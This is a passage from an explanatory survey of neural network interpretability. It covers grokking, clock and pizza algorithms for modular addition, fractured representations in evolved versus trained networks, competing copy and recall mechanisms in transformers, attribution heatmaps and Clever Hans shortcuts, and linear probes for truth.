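Their own hypothesis is that general rules produce more regular activations than memorised answers do. To test it, they trained a second network, called a unified factored organizer (UFO), alongside the transformer. The UFO compresses the transformer's activations to two numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. The transformer's loss includes the reconstruction error, so training favours activations that compress well. The best version, applied to attention weights, cut the median to 8,000 steps with weight decay, about 12 times faster than the baseline, and to 11,000 steps without weight decay, about 114 times faster than the baseline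 for that setting.

The method is unreliable. Without weight decay, two of the eight runs of the best version failed to grok within the step limit, and a version applied to MLP activations grokked only once in eight runs. The step counts also exclude the training of the second network. A version whose compressor had frozen random weights still brought the median down to 33,000 steps, so some of the benefit comes from the bottleneck rather than from what the second network learns about good representations. That still supports the broader idea that pressure towards simple activations can displace memorised solutions.

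### Clocks, pizzas and one algorithm behind both

Even when a network learns a general rule for modular addition, the data do not determine how it carries the rule out. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks use the clock method and others a method they named after pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on circles. The clock method then multiplies coordinates together to add the angles. The pizza method averages the two points, which gives a point somewhere inside the circle, and works out the answer from the slice in which that point lies. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza logits for circle k as

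logit(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, and the second is the clock's formula. The first factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 97, circle 1 is almost useless for adding 0 and 48, because the first factor is 0.016. On circle 2 the same numbers are almost at the same point and the factor is nearly 1, so a network with several circles can add pairs that one circle alone handles poorly.

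The clock method needs multiplication, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, the common kind that outputs zero for negative inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or random starting weights could change which method it learned, and that some networks ran more than one method in parallel. Gradient descent therefore leaves redundant solutions in place even when they generalise perfectly.

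Later work disputes how different the pizza and clock methods are. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In a pizza network with modulus 59, a neuron on circle 15 that is strongly active for one number is also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Its activity therefore narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number. Groups of neurons on other circles narrow it in other ways, and the answer is the number that their combined activity supports most strongly. The same pattern appears in a clock network.

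The number of mechanisms in these networks therefore depends on the level of description. The abstract algorithm explains why both kinds of network give the right answer. But a researcher must also know whether a network uses the pizza method to predict which sums it answers with least confidence, because only that method has blind spots.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks trained on modular addition often find a compact solution eventually, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that this is not typical. Under their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to split one concept into disconnected pieces (fracture), and changing one piece tends to disturb unrelated ones (entanglement). They compare the result to spaghetti code full of copy-pasted logic. Their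 ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and varies independently of the others.

Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that each draw one image of a skull. The input is a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and the output is the pixel's colour. By running a network on every pixel, the researchers can display each neuron's activations as an image that shows everything the neuron does, which is possible for few other networks.

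The first skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the networks that drew those favourites, sometimes adding neurons, so a skull could emerge without anyone aiming for one. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that drew the skull into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then took a second network with the same layers but random starting weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the image, and the two skulls look identical.

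The networks look very different inside. In the evolved one, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of its neurons compute a pattern that has not already appeared in an earlier layer. The trained network's neurons show irregular, finely detailed patches that bear little resemblance to a skull, and the two halves of the image don't become symmetric until the output layer.

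The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network that draws a skull, changing some weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, and most changes leave a recognisable, orderly skull. In an evolved network that draws an apple, changing a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, varying a weight usually distorts the image meaninglessly or changes several things at once, such as the apple's size and its stem.

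Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might have neat features along directions that don't line up with single neurons. They redrew the activations along their principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and found only slightly more order. They also varied weights along random directions, which should not favour either network's choice of neurons. The evolved network's skull still changed in orderly ways, while the trained network's skull still fell apart. The disorder also persisted when they trained networks made only of ReLU neurons.

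Gradient descent is less clearly the cause. Earlier researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its images as fixed targets, without people choosing, and got networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. Picbreeder's users found symmetry by chance long before any image looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent optimizes directly for the skull image and can learn each half separately.

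Two papers from 2026 suggest that the contrast between evolved and trained networks is a matter of degree. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle et al., 2026) reran Picbreeder with a vision-language model choosing the images. The one skull network it examined was less fractured than the trained one, but had no weights that neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah et al., 2026) kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised the remaining weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Many of the resulting features were symmetric. The paper also reduced a densely connected network from 5,477 weights to 343 by alternately removing near-duplicate neurons and retraining, and again found more orderly features. Other methods of pruning to the same size gave no comparable result.

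Do and colleagues measure how orderly a network is by the share of its weights that can change while a vision-language model still recognises the object the network draws. A network could score well only because most of its weights have little effect, so the pictures of individual neurons are better evidence than the scores. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original skull study, applied their compression method to a Picbreeder butterfly and got more symmetric neurons in some runs, with slightly lower accuracy. One of their successful networks contained many redundant neurons, so a representation can become more regular without becoming less redundant. Gradient descent can evidently find more orderly solutions, but so far only with additional techniques such as compression.

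### Whether large models are fractured too

When a network is trained to draw a single image, its training data contain every pixel it will ever have to produce, so there are no new cases where a general rule would do better than a patchwork of special cases. A language model has limited capacity and trains on an enormous variety of text, which should favour reusable rules. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation of symmetry, or might only produce more fractured ones with a lower loss, but they have not run the experiment.

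Kumar and colleagues have little direct evidence from large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different procedures for stationery and animals, but it might equally have used one unreliable procedure that received a worse input in the second case. GPT-4 gets both right, which fits either a single unified procedure or several procedures with fewer gaps. The October 2026 revision still relies on examples like these, from GPT-3 and GPT-4o, and still presents the hypothesis as a position for others to test.

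The paper also suggests that a model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time may develop separate arithmetic for each. The evidence from inside models is more mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition features in very different contexts, which a fully fractured model would not do, but the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B appear to implement a collection of partial rules.

Kumar and colleagues' argument is stronger for subjects that rarely come up in the training data. The efficiency theory of grokking suggests something similar. If a critical dataset size applies separately to each topic, a model trained on trillions of words could have a general rule for common problems and memorised fragments for rare ones. Nobody has measured such thresholds in a large language model, where thousands of skills share the same weights.

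The main evidence on the other side is that large models come to resemble each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether they place the same items close together. If one model's nearest neighbours for a photo of a beach were certain photos of coasts, for example, they checked whether another model's were the same photos. More capable vision models agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had trained on text and the vision models on images. Huh and colleagues propose that all these models are converging on a shared representation of the world. The agreement between language and vision models was still low, at most about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical nearest neighbours, and they leave open how much of the gap is noise.

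Such convergence would be surprising if every large model were an arbitrary patchwork. But the measure only compares which inputs a network treats as similar, and it cannot detect whether one mechanism or several produced the similarity. For example, clock and pizza networks place their numbers on the same kind of circle, then add them in different ways. Comparing the networks before the addition would show close agreement.

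## How mechanisms compete when they favour different answers

Two mechanisms that agree throughout training can still favour different answers to a new prompt. Researchers can create such a conflict with a prompt that contradicts something the model has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recall from training favours "Apple", while copying from the prompt favours "Google". Neither answer is plainly a mistake, since "Redefine" is arguably an instruction to give the false one. Because the two mechanisms support different tokens, researchers can tell their contributions apart.

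### Which heads favour the false answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave 10,000 prompts of this form to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and a similar set to the larger Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 favoured the false token about 96% of the time. To see which heads were responsible, the researchers used direct logit attribution at the last position and defined each head's effect as

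Δ = (contribution to the false token's logit) − (contribution to the true token's logit)

A head with a positive Δ favours "Google". Several heads in the later layers had large positive values. Two others, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) and L11H10, opposed them and accounted for about 70% of the negative Δ in the network. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

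These two heads support the fact, but Δ alone doesn't show how. A head that adds 2 to "Apple" and a head that subtracts 2 from "Google" both have a Δ of −2. Ortu and colleagues therefore measured the two logits separately. L10H7 and L11H10 each lowered the false token's logit by a little over 1, more than any other head in the network, and contributed less to the true token's logit than the average head in their layers. They also attended mainly to the false word in the prompt, as the copying heads did. They push "Google" down and evidently don't retrieve the fact that Apple developed the iPhone. "Apple" wins if other components have already given it a high enough score.

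The researchers also strengthened this effect. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by five raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised its share from 30% to 50%.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained what L10H7 does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 predict "love", a word that has just appeared. L10H7 responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction. The paper calls this copy suppression, and it works the same way whether or not the copied word would be true.

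Much of their evidence comes from the head's weights, which determine where it attends and what it writes there. For 96% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a prediction of that token makes the head attend to the same token more than to any other. For 85%, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. These calculations assume an idealised input, so the researchers also tested the head on web text. They deleted everything it does except copy suppression and compared the damage with that from ablating its whole direct effect on the output:

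share explained = 1 − D_partial / D_full

Each D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities are from the original model's. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The researchers also found signs of similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs in Pythia models, but did not work out their mechanisms in the same detail.

### Turning a single head up or down

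In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the country's capital. On nearly 63,000 such prompts, Pythia-1.4b gave the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised capital 43% of the time. The researchers then identified a "memory head" that favoured the memorised answer and multiplied its value vectors, which carry the information it moves, by −0.7. After this change, the model gave the city from the prompt 86.2% of the time and the memorised capital 4% of the time.

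Shifting answers the other way was harder, as amplifying the head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%. The same settings also failed on CounterFact, the broader set of facts from which Ortu and colleagues built their prompts. There the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones.

The "memory head" may be misnamed. Yu and colleagues selected the head using a difference between two logits, which has the same ambiguity as Δ. They also found that its weights are closely tied to geographical words, but their analysis shows only which words a head affects, not whether it raises or lowers their logits. If the head suppresses the copying of place names, multiplying it by a negative number would make it copy them. That would explain why reversing the head worked so well and why strengthening it did so little for recall.

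### Whether these heads oppose falsehoods or copying

Ortu and colleagues described their two heads as part of a mechanism for factual recall, which leaves open whether the heads respond only to falsehoods. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads oppose only falsehoods, strengthening them should not reduce the share of true answers. But GPT-2's share fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at the higher setting, often continuing with "the" or "also" instead. This is strong evidence that the heads suppress copying in general.

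A second replication, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, points the same way. It also found a fault in the original data. Ortu and colleagues meant to use only facts that each model knew, but without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true token on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the set and added a version that ends with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", instead of repeating the sentence. These are GPT-2's answers before and after they multiplied the two heads' attention by five:

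| Prompt ends with | Heads | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The table has zeros because the researchers kept only prompts on which the unaltered model gave one of the two answers. On the questions, strengthening the heads removed almost 2,000 false answers but added only about 600 true ones. When copying is suppressed, the model can give another answer, but that answer doesn't always come from recall. The table also shows that asking a question increased true answers about as much as intervening on the heads did.

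In the original two models, both replications again found a few influential heads in the later layers, and strengthening them still helped the models give the true answer when the researchers changed the opening word or the sentence structure. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by the same amounts, the model mostly kept giving the false answer.

However, many of the prompts were a poor test of recall. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the true answer was part of the subject, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could copy it from there instead of recalling it. With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 answered truthfully on 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the rest. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which apparently relies more on recall.

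A head's role can also vary with the subject matter. One Pythia-6.9B head favours the false answer when the answer is a location and the true one when it is a language. Its average Δ is close to zero, so a researcher looking only at averages would dismiss it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false token. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true token, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to about 22%. Either more heads influence the answer in this model, or direct logit attribution misses the important ones.

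*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) re-tested the capitals experiment more broadly, across 31 models. Larger models tended to favour the memorised answer, as Yu and colleagues had found, but the wording of the question could matter far more than size. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with phrases such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which context heads and memory heads could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly. A list of "fact heads" and "copying heads" may therefore not hold for prompts unlike those used to identify them.

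### Known names and the tendency to decline

Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a different conflict, between answering and declining to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", apparently a guess. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. The later training that teaches the model to act as an assistant discourages invented answers. In the attribution graph for the apology, features for sports still push towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them.

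The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. But for Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the features. Activating the "known" features on the Batkin question made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the successful interventions were far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

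The mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known" features were weakly active. Inhibiting them strengthened the "can't answer" features, and with enough inhibition the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and in that case the "known" features stayed inactive. The model thus uses a shortcut, treating a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer. In the Karpathy case, this shortcut produced an invented answer even though the model had a mechanism for avoiding one.

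Fluency can also compete with refusal. Anthropic notes that features that promote grammar and consistency push a model to finish a sentence it has begun.

### Addition, inhibition and gating

In the simplest case, the model adds the mechanisms' contributions. Copying and copy suppression both contribute to the false token's logit, recall contributes to the true token's, and the token with the higher total becomes the model's top prediction. The losing mechanism stays active. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) gives an example from training, where heads that favour copying kept their effect after heads for the correct answer had come to determine the output.

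With inhibition, one mechanism weakens another before it can contribute much. Suppose the "can't answer" features would normally add 3 to the logit for an apology, and the known-name features cut that to 1. Direct logit attribution would show only the reduced contribution of 1. If a researcher ablates the known-name features, the contribution returns to 3, whereas a mechanism that had only been outweighed would contribute the same amount before and after the ablation. Components that compensate for damage can cause a similar rise, so the test works best when the researcher can also trace the inhibiting connection. Copy suppression resembles both inhibition and outweighing. The head responds to an earlier prediction, as an inhibitor would, but it subtracts from the resulting logit and leaves the copying heads running.

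Gating happens when an earlier part of the network determines which mechanism is used, without itself favouring either answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, for example, features for the type of expression steer shared intermediate results towards one circuit instead of another. The change from a repeated sentence to a question may have a similar effect in GPT-2, though nobody has traced this step by step. Heads that copy by continuing a repeated pattern have less to continue when the prompt is a question.

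Early layers may determine a network's answer before the logit lens can detect it. The lens converts the residual stream after each layer into token scores as though that layer were the last. Using it, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the scores for the true and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of each network. That is when the preference becomes readable as a choice between tokens, but a gate in an early layer could already have determined the choice in a form that the lens can't read. The lens is also known to be less reliable in early layers.

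### Telling competition from checks and balances

A component that opposes the leading answer may be useful. L10H7 seems harmful on any task where the right answer is a copy, but GPT-2 predicts ordinary text better with it than without it. L10H7 also makes the model less overconfident, whereas most heads do the opposite. The usual training loss, −log p, penalizes overconfidence. Raising the probability of the leading answer from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only about 0.01 if that answer is right, but raises it by 0.69 if the answer is wrong and there is only one alternative. McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect and not the reason such heads form.

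One way to tell a check from a competitor is to remove the mechanism it opposes. A check should then have less effect. L10H7, for example, attends more to a name when other heads are copying that name, and has little effect when there is nothing to suppress. A competitor such as recall draws on its own source of information, so it should still support "Apple" whether or not anything is copying "Google".

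Two mechanisms also can't compete unless both can produce an answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8B who wrote various books, with no false statement in the prompt, the models recalled none of the authors. If one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, this doesn't show that copying overrode recall, because the model couldn't recall the true author anyway. A model can also stop giving an answer it knows when the prompt contains no competing answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which adding a passage to a question displaced the trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Experiments that measure competition should therefore compare the false statement with both an unrelated statement and no statement.

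A model's training history can show why some of its mechanisms oppose others. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models temporarily preferred the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, well below chance, even though its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. Some attention heads were already copying the repeated name, and replacing their output with an average reduced the error. The head that would later do most to suppress that name put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later, that share had risen to 85% and the model was recovering.

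Dahiya and Blondin then copied the suppressing head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. Across three model sizes, this closed 35–68% of the gap between the early and final preferences for the right name and raised accuracy to 69–89%. They don't know why copying develops first. Without the suppressing head, the early model had done worse than chance, but a researcher who saw only the finished model would find that head suppressing "John" while other heads promoted it, and might conclude that they were working against each other.

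## Finding shortcuts and beliefs with attribution and probes

The researchers who studied the iPhone and Poland prompts wrote the conflicts themselves, so they knew which answers were in conflict. A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find, but two widely used methods can help. Input attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Probing tests what a simple classifier can read from the model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Both methods nearly always produce a result, so much of the work is checking whether that result reflects the model.

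### Dividing a score among the inputs

Attribution divides one of a network's outputs, such as an image classifier's score for "horse", among its inputs, in this case the pixels. The obvious tool, the gradient, measures how much the score would change if one input changed slightly, so it fails once the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is responsible for the entire score.

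Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the network's score, i indexes the input features, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the actual input x. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole change in the score.

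Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, F = min(x₁, x₂). Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to these values, the inputs are α and 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Another method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective.

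The choice of baseline can matter just as much. If the baseline is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first input equals its baseline value, so x₂ gets the whole attribution of 1. For the same reason, black pixels get no attribution with a black baseline, even if the network recognised a black horse by its colour.

Attribution can also miss a cue that would take over if another were absent. Suppose a cow detector outputs the larger of a background cue with value 1 and a shape cue with value 0.9. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns an attribution of 1 to the background and 0 to the shape. Yet removing the background would lower the score only to 0.9.

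Integrated gradients also have limited use for studying fragmentation because they always give the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function, however differently the networks work inside. Sundararajan and colleagues require this deliberately, since they want to explain the output and not the implementation. A model with one landmark head would therefore look identical to a model with two half-strength copies. Researchers who want to see inside can instead apply attribution to the connections between components. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove uniqueness from different sets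 of axioms.

### The horse and the source tag

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face. Machine learning researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue.

The best-known case also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses well. To see why, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time:

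R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

R_j is the share of the score assigned to neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j's activation. The method divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this backward through the network until the whole score is spread over the pixels as a heatmap.

The neural network's heatmap centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a small source tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell sharply and the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

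Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort heatmaps, because a person can inspect only so many. It computes a heatmap for every image of interest, shrinks them all to the same size and groups similar ones for a person to review. For horses there were four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a source tag in portrait photos, and a source tag in landscape photos. The classifier therefore used different evidence in different pictures to reach the same label. However, the last two groups apparently reflect the same cue in photos of different shapes, so separate groups don't always mean separate rules.

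SpRAy also revealed a shortcut the neural network used to recognise aeroplanes. The network can only process square photos, so the software pads their edges. The padding around a photo of an aeroplane is mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

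### Testing heatmaps on planted shortcuts

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a heatmap highlights a watermark because the model uses it or because it stands out. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks.

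The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 on similar photos to 0.79 on photos where the watermark was uninformative. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example, here a dog, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.) But five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, barely distinguished these networks from the second group. In every group, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test photo explained 45–67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training or merely common explained 2–3%.

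The attribution maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained on images without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant white instead of black. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

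A heatmap could therefore highlight a source tag even if the classifier ignored it. The horse result holds up because Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut and pasted the tag and saw the classifier's answer change. Heatmaps alone are much weaker evidence. Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of each attribution, so their analysis can't distinguish a watermark that raised the score from one that lowered it.

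Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that attribution failed to reveal shortcuts when users didn't know what to look for, especially subtle ones such as a background blur. It could also suggest a shortcut that the model wasn't using.

Grouping the heatmaps does not solve this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried SpRAy on small datasets, most of which had 1,000 images and ten examples of each exception to the shortcut. SpRAy worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. On photos of faces, where a bold watermark usually appeared with a smile, it flagged 30 unsmiling faces as having the bold watermark, but only 6 did. When the shortcut was predicting blond hair from gender, SpRAy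 gave no usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew most of the groups by hand, knowing what they hoped to find.

In some of these failures, SpRAy may have found shortcuts that nobody had planted. It often grouped people in the hair photos by background colour, and in a set of tissue images it picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. The test counted only the planted shortcut, but an auditor would probably want to know about the others too.

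Methods built for more specific situations have done better. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text. It measures how much each contributes to a prediction and flags inputs where the balance is unusual. At one setting, this caught 81% of planted text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4.4% of inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in another. The approach suits shortcuts that appear occasionally, because if a model relied on a shortcut for most inputs, that would look normal.

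*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the source of a prediction in the training images. To test this, the paper added a coloured patch to a varying share of the dog photos, trained a network on each version of the dataset, and examined pictures of ships with the same patch. The larger the share of dog photos with the patch, the more the attribution concentrated on the patch.

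*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in a text classifier's mistakes rather than in a heatmap. Suppose film reviews that mention an Oscar are usually positive. The method collects negative reviews that mention one and checks whether the classifier calls them positive more often than negative reviews without the word. A higher rate suggests that the classifier relies on the word or on something that often appears with it. The method then edits the text to find out which. It can only test cues that someone has listed or an earlier step has proposed.

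### What a probe can read

A heatmap says nothing about what the network computes between input and output. For that, researchers often train a probe. A common version, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, apply to true and false statements, is

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the residual stream at the statement's last token in some layer, μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is a list of learned weights. The probe is linear because it only adds up the entries of h − μ, each multiplied by a weight. If the probe also works on new statements, w is a candidate for a "truth direction".

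In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 entries. With fewer training statements than that, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones, so its score on the training statements means very little. Even a good score on new examples could come from the probe learning the task itself, rather than reading out what the model already represents. A control task checks for this by using meaningless labels. For example, the researcher tosses a coin once for each word in the vocabulary and trains the same type of probe to predict the result wherever the word appears. The probe can succeed only by memorising words. A score of 97% on parts of speech is unimpressive if the probe also scores 95% on the coin tosses, but if it scores only 60% on them, the activations probably make parts of speech easy to read.

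Another control keeps the real labels but randomizes the model's weights. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. The probes evidently relied on something the model had learned in training.

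The weights of a good probe may still point in a misleading direction. Suppose one neuron's activation is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, plus some noise, and a second neuron contains only the same noise. The best way to read truth is to subtract the second from the first, so the probe's weights are 1 and −1. But truth affects only the first neuron, and a researcher who steers the model along the probe's weights will also disturb the second. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative that avoids this,

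v = cov(h, y) / var(y)

where y is the label. Each entry of v measures how much one activation changes with the label. In this example v is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second.

### From present to used

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. A language model's activations might reveal how long a sentence is, for instance, without the length having any effect on the next word. To find out, the researcher has to intervene, for example with activation patching along a single direction:

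h_new = h + (u · h_other − u · h) u

Here u is v scaled to length 1, and h_other comes from a different input. The formula replaces only the part of h along u. If we take that part from a run on a false statement and put it into a run on a true one, the model may switch its answer from true to false. If it does, later layers use something along that direction.

Judging the size of the effect requires a baseline, usually the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. Redundancy can also hide a real effect, as it does when researchers patch whole components. Bao and colleagues did not run this test on their own probes, but they cite 2023 experiments by Marks and Tegmark in which shifting activations along the line between the averages for true and false statements strongly affected the model. Poulis and colleagues also leave the model's outputs for later work, so most of what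 follows is about what probes can detect.

### Whether truth has one direction

If a model had a single internal marker for truth, a probe trained on some true and false statements should work on others. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early probing methods and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. One, a small neural network trained on labelled statements, failed on negated versions of those statements.

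Poulis and colleagues repeated this kind of test at every layer of four models, and report mainly on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, where chance is 0.5. They ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, so their scores still separated true from false, but in the wrong order.

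A feature for "this city and this country belong together" would have exactly that effect. It's active for the true plain statement about Paris and France, and for the false statement that Paris is not in France. In general, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A simple model of the activations is then

h = μ + τ·g + τ·p·s

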